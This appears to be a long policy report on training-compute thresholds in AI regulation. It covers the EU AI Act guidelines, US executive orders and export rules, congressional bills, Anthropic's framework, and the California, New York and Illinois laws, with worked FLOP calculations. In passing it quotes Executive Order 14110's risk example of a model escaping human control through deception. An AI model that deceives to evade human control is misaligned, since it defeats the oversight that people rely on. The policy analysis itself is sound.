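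The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, set up a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on which models are general-purpose and which of those pose systemic risk. The Commission had earlier announced that the AI Office would draw on a research project at the Centre for the same purpose. The guidelines take the experts' input into account, but it is hard to tell how much they shaped the final numbers, because the explanation of the 10^23 threshold does not separate their advice from the Commission's own reasoning. The Commission concedes in the guidelines that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It will keep looking for other criteria that small companies can check easily, and may use benchmarks.

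### What a provider has to count

The Commission generally requires providers to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. This is much broader than the rule Heim and Koessler wanted, which would count only pre-training compute.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that updates the parameters | Testing, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave |
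| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples later thrown away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merged or used as a starting point | Training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
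| | Experiments whose results only taught the staff something |

The rule on synthetic data can decide a model's status, as an invented example shows. A company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Of those tokens, 2 trillion came from the company's larger model, which has 400 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because the model only runs forwards:

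2 × 400 billion × 2 trillion = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. The compute that trained the larger model does not count. If the company instead generated 20 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth, the discarded text would count too. Generation would then take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to 2.2 × 10^25, more than twice the threshold. The finished model has the same size and the same amount of training data in both cases, so an outsider applying the short formula would get 6 × 10^24 each time and conclude that the model was exempt.

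Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, since the model produces many answers during training and the developer rewards only some of them. The guidelines do not give this as an example, but the general rule presumably covers the computation spent on all the answers.

Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. They must count every operation equally, whatever the number format, so a company gains no legal advantage by training with less precise arithmetic. The 16% gap between the two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B would fall well within that margin. The guidelines' example of a notification gives a figure of 2.3 × 10^25, but the true value could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25, so the second significant figure means little.

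The margin matters more near the threshold. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25. If an estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true value could be on either side of the threshold. This band is still much narrower than the factor of 3 in either direction that Epoch AI allows for its best estimates.

### Modified models and the one-third rule

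A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become the provider of the result. The Act does not specify how much change this takes. Under the guidelines, the indicative limit is one third: the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For an original of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, such as Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is:

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP

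For a model of that size, reaching the limit would mean further training on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used. Chip rental alone would cost about $16 million, at $1.80 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilisation. Ordinary fine-tuning stays well below the limit. At 1% of the original compute, it would take 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and even at 14%, the highest share Heim and Koessler cited in 2024, it would take 5.3 × 10^24, less than half the limit.

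Under this rule, a company could spend 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on modifying Llama 3.1 405B and remain below the limit, although a new general-purpose model trained with the same compute would fall under the presumption. The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute, so a fixed number would treat modifiers of large models more strictly. It admits that few modifications currently reach a third and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still treat a smaller but unusually dangerous modification as a new model.

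Companies that exceed the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model take on all the duties for that class, including notification, but their technical documentation need only cover the modification.

Modifiers often do not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they cannot estimate it either, the limit for a systemic-risk model becomes a third of the 10^25 threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, instead of a third of the original model's compute. A public database could therefore change a modifier's legal position. For an undisclosed model, a credible estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would nearly quadruple the limit, to 1.27 × 10^25. The guidelines do not address whether a modifier may rely on a third party's estimate.

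There also seems to be a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company does not become a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. The first company's model is still at 9 × 10^24. On a plain reading of the guidelines, neither company has to notify the Commission, though the first would have had to if it had done the extra training itself.

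### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year and depended on cooperation. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer of access, while Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide access to its Mythos model.

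Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of laws, sets out the procedures for appointing outside experts to evaluate models and for opening cases that may lead to a fine.

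The AI Office used the first of these powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, possibly because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote about the enforcement effort on LinkedIn that weekend.

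Accounts also differ on how many companies received questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission put the total at more than 30. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen divided them into about 10 companies with the most advanced models, which received questions about safety, and about 20 that received questions about copyright and training data. Mondaq puts more than 30 in the copyright group alone. Virkkunen's account is more likely to be right, because she is the commissioner in charge and her figures roughly match the official total.

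The safety requests covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute.

It is not entirely clear how binding the requests are. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". If the AI Office sends a simple request about an AI system rather than a model, the recipient need not answer but can be fined for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, Mondaq describes fines both for ignoring a request and for answering it incorrectly. A model provider would therefore be unwise to ignore a request because it is called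 "simple".

Mätzler also reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their specific duties. The AI Office must therefore have a working idea of which companies are in that class. About ten recipients would be close to the 12 developers with models above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's database, but nobody outside the Commission can compare the names. The Commission at first identified no recipients. By October Virkkunen had confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, and cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* also names the two American firms.

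Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### What the Commission can learn and outsiders cannot check

The Commission can obtain facts that no public database could collect. It should hear about a large model before training starts, whereas Epoch AI usually has to wait for an announcement. It can find out how much synthetic data a company generated and discarded, how much compute went into reinforcement learning, and how many businesses in the EU use the model. It may also learn of models that the public never sees. Under the guidelines, a model that a company uses only internally still counts as being on the market if that use is essential to a product or service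 for others or affects people's rights in the Union.

Most of this will stay confidential because the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. The compute figures are the companies' own estimates. To judge whether they are plausible, the AI Office can demand the underlying documents and compare the figures with public estimates.

Article 52 sets no deadline for publishing the list of systemic-risk models, and it lets the Commission withhold information to protect trade secrets and intellectual property. The list may overlap little with Epoch AI's count of 33 models, the newest of which date from mid-2025. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, so an official list published before then could consist mainly of later models that Epoch AI has not yet added.

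Outsiders will also find it hard to interpret a model's absence from the list. The model may have used less compute than the database suggests. The provider may have failed to notify the Commission, or have persuaded it that the model poses no systemic risk. The model may also be in the class, with its name withheld by the Commission. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish compute figures or its reasons for accepting a provider's arguments, so even a complete list of names would not rule out some of these explanations.

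The AI Office has opened a complaints tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on general-purpose models. Someone who noticed that a model with estimated training compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP was missing from the official list would have good grounds for using one of them. The Commission has not yet published the list, however, so estimates cannot be checked against it.

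## United States federal policy: the 10^26 threshold from 2023 to 2026

The United States put the first compute threshold into effect, and it lasted less than 15 months. President Biden set it at 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government issued an export rule based on the same number a week before the revocation and dropped it that May. Since June 2026, the executive branch has instead relied on a classified test of models' hacking ability. The 10^26 threshold still appears in bills before Congress and in state laws whose drafters copied it.

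### Executive Order 14110

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the order defined the models it covered in two complementary ways. One definition described a "dual-use foundation model" in general terms, as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* quotes the order's examples, which include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons and escaping human control through deception. A developer could not be sure from this description whether its model qualified.

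Under the other definition, a company had to report a model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. Because integer (whole-number) operations counted, a company could not avoid the threshold by changing its number format. This numerical test was much narrower than the general description. Llama 2 70B, for example, has tens of billions of parameters, but Epoch AI estimates that its training took 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/120 of the 10^26 threshold.

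Companies above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about current or planned training, how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, and how the model performed in safety tests. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, starting at a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. At the H100's ordinary 16-bit speed, that takes about 101,000 chips. Such a cluster, running at 40% utilisation, would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days:

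10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.40) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The government would therefore know of a machine that could train a covered model within a month, even if its owner had not announced any model.

### Why 10^26, and which models exceeded it

The order doesn't explain the number. Both model thresholds were provisional and were to apply until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions, which it was then to update regularly.

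The drafters probably wanted to cover the next generation of models and leave existing ones alone. GPT-4, the largest model known in October 2023, had used about a fifth of 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate. At the long-run growth rate of 4.4-fold a year, the largest training run would have reached 10^26 about 13 months after GPT-4's release, in the spring of 2024. It took until February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3. The high threshold also excluded small companies, since renting the chips alone cost nearly $130 million for a run of that size. These effects don't prove what the drafters intended.

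No publicly known model exceeded the general threshold while the order was in force. The order may still have applied to Grok-3, because xAI released it four weeks after the revocation and must have been training it, or at least planning to train it, while the reporting duty existed.

By contrast, at least one model had already passed the biological threshold. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University presented in 2023, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. By the short formula, that is 6 × 10^23 FLOP. In 2024 the American company EvolutionaryScale reported about 10^24 FLOP for ESM3, another protein model that an inventory of language models would have left out.

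### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Companies would have to declare any training run above 10^26 operations, and any cluster above 10^20 operations per second, that they had or planned to have within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. Companies would have to measure a cluster's speed "without sparsity", so they could not use the doubled figure from NVIDIA's datasheet.

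The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed the thresholds. A public database at the time would have listed no released models above 10^26. The two results are compatible because the rule also covered clusters and future training runs, which a list of released models doesn't include. Earlier that year, the bureau had surveyed developers as a pilot for the rule.

The proposal never became a final rule. Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

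### The AI Diffusion Framework and its open-weight exemption

A week before the revocation, the same bureau issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule rested on export-control law, so the revocation of Biden's order did not end it. Most of it concerned the sale of advanced chips abroad, but it also made the weights of some models a controlled export for the first time. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

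The control applied to closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. Open-weight models were exempt at any size. Closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model were also exempt, because foreign buyers could already download something better.

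In January 2025 the second exemption had no practical effect. The largest open-weight model was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so any weaker closed model was very likely below 10^26 FLOP and already outside the control. The exemption would begin to have an effect once someone published the weights of a model above the threshold.

Suppose an American company has a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and a Chinese company then publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26. If training compute is the measure of power, the American company no longer needs an export licence. To take advantage of this, the American company has to know that the Chinese model exists, that its weights are public, and how much compute its training took. The bureau needs the same facts to tell a lawful export from an illegal one. Both therefore need an inventory of open-weight models, with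 dates and compute figures, that covers foreign developers.

Such a rule needs a more complete and current inventory than a count does. If a list of 200 models lacks three, the count is off by 1.5%. But the Diffusion Framework depended on a single entry, the most powerful open-weight model in the world. If the list lacked that model, the answer was wrong for every closed model it outranked. Even if Epoch AI met its two-week target for listing major models, an exporter would have ample time to ship weights before a new model appeared in the database.

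The compute figure would often be uncertain as well. Anyone can count an open-weight model's parameters from the published files, but the developer may not disclose how much training data it used. If 2 × 10^26 were an outside estimate accurate to within a factor of 3, the probability that the Chinese model exceeded 1.5 × 10^26 would be about 67%, by the method used above for Epoch AI's confidence labels, and an exporter relying on that estimate would run a one-in-three risk of breaking the law. Ranking the models by test scores would avoid the compute estimate, but someone would have to choose the tests and run them on every serious candidate.

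Nobody had to solve these problems, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Companies would have had to start complying with most of the rule two days later. The department cited the burden on companies and the damage to relations with countries that faced limits on chip purchases, but did not single out the treatment of open-weight models.

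### Executive Order 14409: a classified test

The administration had no comparable measure for about a year. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes the administration's renewed concern to Mythos, a model that Anthropic released to a restricted group in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered requiring a government review before release. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which makes the review voluntary.

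The order selects models by their "advanced cyber capabilities", not by compute, and its text contains no number of operations, parameters or users (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It instructs several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking these capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of military networks, makes the determination after consulting other officials.

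A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

For the risk the order addresses, a direct test has an advantage over compute because it can identify a small model that is unusually good at breaking into computers and exclude a huge model that isn't. But developers cannot calculate the test result in advance, as they can with compute. Outsiders could not list the covered frontier models even with Epoch AI's complete database, because neither the tests nor the passing score is public.

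The agencies had until 1 August to set up the process. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that month that many details remained confidential. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no public definition of the term in the order. It mainly objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres with the necessary security clearance, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, while the agencies keep the final decision.

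The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major companies decline to take part. A public inventory could help modestly by showing officials which companies have recently trained large models but have not been in touch, though the order does not require officials to check one.

According to CSIS, separate testing agreements allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for publishing the results.

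The government has also restricted particular models without using a general threshold. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, it used export controls to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic suspended both. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access resumed the next day. Under the Diffusion Framework, a company would at least have known in advance which models were subject to control.

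### Proposals in Congress

Most of the federal bills have kept 10^26. They differ more in which companies they cover and in who may change the number.

| Measure | Training compute | Company size | Who can change the coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | No test | Commerce Department |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | 10^26 | Not part of the definition | Energy Secretary, with Congress's approval |
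| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | 10^25 | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research and development | An agency, reviewing the criteria yearly |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | 10^26, including later training | For the main duties, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years | Commerce Department, upwards only |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | No test | No test | Director of the NSA |

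Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would require a joint resolution of Congress for any new definition. This requirement would protect companies from an overzealous official but make the definition very slow to change.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found its main definitions largely in line with recent state laws. The draft's thresholds included annual revenue of $500 million, and Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, expected them to cover companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.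 Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft and put the safety rules into a separate bill.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to hire an outside auditor every year. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also undergo reviews by government-licensed assessors.

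The bill counts the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold. It is less clear whether routine fine-tuning counts. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions only "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modification.

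A more serious flaw is that the bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Officials would have to set the number so that it covers all models that pose catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Every two years they would have to decide whether an increase is warranted and publish their reasons. A public database would help with that review, particularly in estimating how many models a higher threshold would exempt. If it instead showed that dangerous models were being trained with less than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

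In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a package including the bill could reach a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Anthropic's 10^25 proposal

Anthropic published its own framework on 10 June (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, an earlier Anthropic proposal, had discussed financial thresholds, such as $100 million in annual revenue. The new framework (Anthropic, 2026) adds a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the same as the European one. It covers developers that exceed this threshold and at least one of the two financial thresholds in the table. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall and that a capability test may eventually be a better criterion. The framework's scope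 provisions do not specify which stages of training count towards the compute threshold.

Anthropic's framework has a lower compute threshold than the FRONTIER Act, but its financial tests exclude some companies that the Act covers. The framework would cover a company with a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $600 million in annual AI revenue, while the Act would not. A second company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earns $30 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI development. Over three years it has $90 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending, so it is a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, but it meets neither of Anthropic's financial tests. A regulator would need company accounts as well as a model database to work out whom either proposal covers.

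Anthropic has since turned its framework into a draft bill and shown it to congressional offices, Politico reported in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if a catastrophe were foreseeable and imminent, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order to block the model. It is unclear whether the draft keeps the figure of 10^25. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives the financial thresholds but attributes them to the June framework.

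The draft may also be harder to update than the framework. Thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but described its rulemaking powers as almost nonexistent. If those limits also apply to the definition of a covered developer, the yearly review that Anthropic proposed in June would have little force. Other critics in the same post objected that the draft would override state laws and make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company would revise the language on state laws.

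### Would regulation entrench the largest companies?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the opposite complaint in a post quoted in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blaming it for state regulation that hurt start-ups. Regulatory capture here means promoting rules that a company can afford to follow and its competitors cannot. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark answered that simple national standards could protect smaller firms, according to The Decoder.

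*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the argument resumed in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks, who had by then left government, and Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Baker on X that his company tries to propose rules that slow down the leading developers and favour smaller ones, and pointed to the exemptions for companies below a certain revenue or training cost. Sacks then compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap against China, which he expected to impose no such limits. Kahn sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food-safety rules, and that some of China's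 AI laws, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are stricter than American ones.

The text of the June framework supports Amodei on direct costs to start-ups. Renting chips for a 10^25 training run costs about $13 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, but a company that size would be far below both financial thresholds and would have no duties. This exemption creates a safety risk, because it would also cover a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

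The exemptions do less to address the worry about competition among large companies. Techdirt quotes a press report, based on unnamed sources, that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared tighter restrictions would cement the lead of Anthropic and OpenAI. Those executives had an interest in the outcome, and they were worried about the White House's plans, not a compute threshold. Still, a company slightly over a financial threshold would have the same testing and reporting duties as one with a hundred times its revenue, which could absorb the cost more easily. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem with an additional tier for the very largest developers, which Anthropic's framework lacks.

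## California, New York and Illinois: compute combined with company revenue

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for developers of the largest AI models, and all three now use the same two tests. The laws cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked executive order, but only those that also earn more than $500 million a year must meet the full set of duties. The revenue test spares start-ups from those full duties, but it also means regulators need information about companies, while Epoch AI's database lists models.

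### SB 1047 and its cost test

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in 2024. It covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For an original model just above the 10^26 threshold, that compute requirement is close to the limit in the EU's guidelines, which is one-third of the original model's training compute.

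These numbers were provisional. Under SB 1047, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, California's Government Operations Agency was to set the compute thresholds by regulation from January 2027, and the dollar amounts would rise with inflation. If the agency did nothing, the first definition would stay in force.

Developers had to calculate the cost at the average market price of cloud computing when the work began, rather than at what they paid, so an outsider with a compute estimate and a rental price could also apply the test. At $1.80 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilisation, $100 million buys about 7.9 × 10^25 operations, so at first every model above 10^26 would also have passed the cost test. But if the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as a source cited by Heim and Koessler estimates, $100 million would buy 10^26 operations after eight or nine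 months. From then on, the cost test would have decided which models were covered, and the effective compute threshold would have risen as chips got cheaper, reaching 2 × 10^26 about 2.8 years after the start. SB 53, the law California eventually passed, has no cost test, so its compute threshold stays the same unless the legislature changes it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Critics also objected to new liability for harm caused by AI, a compulsory shutdown capability, and a duty on cloud companies to identify their customers (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). The bill would also have required a yearly outside audit from 2026 (California Legislature,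 bill text).

Newsom's point about size is a fair objection to any law that relies on compute alone, but it's hard to reconcile with his signing SB 53 a year later. SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold and does nothing about small models. A September 2025 committee analysis from the California Assembly lists the exclusion of foundation models below the threshold among the changes made to reduce opposition. The two bills differ mainly in how demanding their duties are.

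### What SB 53 covers

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It builds its scope from three definitions, which the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out:

- A **frontier model** is a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained model that can be adapted to many tasks, whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
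- A **frontier developer** is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one.
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The FRONTIER Act would adopt a similar rule federally. SB 53 omits the executive order's lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

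A company can be a frontier developer before it has released anything, because starting to train a frontier model is enough. Affiliates' revenue is included so that a rich company can't avoid being classed as large by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no income. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as large because of its parent Alphabet's revenue, regardless of its own.

Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a fast-growing company can earn enough to qualify as a large frontier developer months before the law classifies it as one. Suppose a start-up earns very little in 2026, releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in February 2027, and earns $700 million that year. It becomes a large frontier developer in January 2028, nearly eleven months after the release. Until then, it has only the duties that apply to every frontier developer.

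| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report on the model | All frontier developers | On releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Inform employees of their rights and not punish those who report catastrophic risks | All frontier developers | Continuously |
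| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large frontier developers | Reviewed yearly, with major changes published within 30 days |
| Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from using its own models internally | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office |

In July 2025, a committee analysis from the California Assembly described a new revenue threshold of $100 million, added to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. By September, lawmakers had raised it to $500 million. The same round of changes removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030.

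### Who decides, and who appears to be covered

Under SB 53, companies classify themselves. The first task in Mondaq's guide for general counsel, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is to work out whether the organisation is a frontier developer and, if so, a large one. A company that concludes its training compute is below 10^26 operations does not have to tell anyone. In the EU, the provider also makes the estimate, but it must send the figure to the Commission if it is above the threshold.

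California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The National Law Review describes that penalty only for large developers, so a small company with a very large model has legal duties but apparently faces no fine for neglecting them.

The documents that companies publish under the Act do not state their models' training compute. A transparency report gives the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Publishing one under SB 53 is weak evidence that the model is above 10^26, which would give a database a lower bound for models it otherwise has no information about. The evidence is weak because the leading developers published similar reports before the law existed and may well publish them for smaller models. A published framework doesn't show that a developer considers itself covered either, because OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntary frameworks by the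 end of 2023.

The likeliest large frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the same five that Hendrix named when a federal draft proposed the same revenue figure. Their revenue, or that of their affiliates, is the easy part. For the compute, analysts have to use outside estimates:

- **xAI:** Grok-3 is above the threshold by Epoch AI's estimate.
- **Meta:** Llama 3.1 405B is well below the threshold, so if Meta is covered, it is because of a later or unreleased model.
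- **OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:** None of them publishes the training compute of its leading models.

Uncertain compute estimates matter less for deciding whether a company is covered than for counting models, because one model above the threshold is enough to cover the company. Suppose a developer has four models, each with a 50% chance of exceeding 10^26. If the errors in the estimates are independent, the chance that at least one model exceeds the threshold is 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%. If all four estimates rest on the same assumption and are right or wrong together, the chance is only 50%. Estimates for a single secretive company are likely to share assumptions, so the true figure is probably in between. Outsiders also cannot see a training run that has begun but has not been announced.

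The revenue test also answers part of a common criticism of the 10^26 threshold. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that the threshold has no strong technical basis and that, though meant for a handful of systems, it will soon cover many more. That growth would be a serious problem if the regulator had to examine every model. Under SB 53, a company with twenty frontier models writes one framework, plus a transparency report for each model. The number of large developers grows only when new companies pass both the compute and revenue tests.

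### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further than SB 53. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the bill set a minimum cost of $100 million alongside the compute threshold and also covered distilled models. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* puts the minimum cost for distilled models at $5 million. It treats the $100 million as an alternative to the compute threshold, but the Center's reading is better because the original bill required a model to exceed both.

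In March 2026, New York amended its law to remove the cost floor and the rule on distilled models and to adopt California's language. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition.

| Law | Compute | Revenue test for a large developer | Registration or audit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | Neither required | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | Registration | January 2027, with registration from November 2026 |
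| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | Yearly independent audit | Audits from 2028 |

*Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam) gives the start dates for New York's Act and the Illinois audits. *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026) gives the date for registration.

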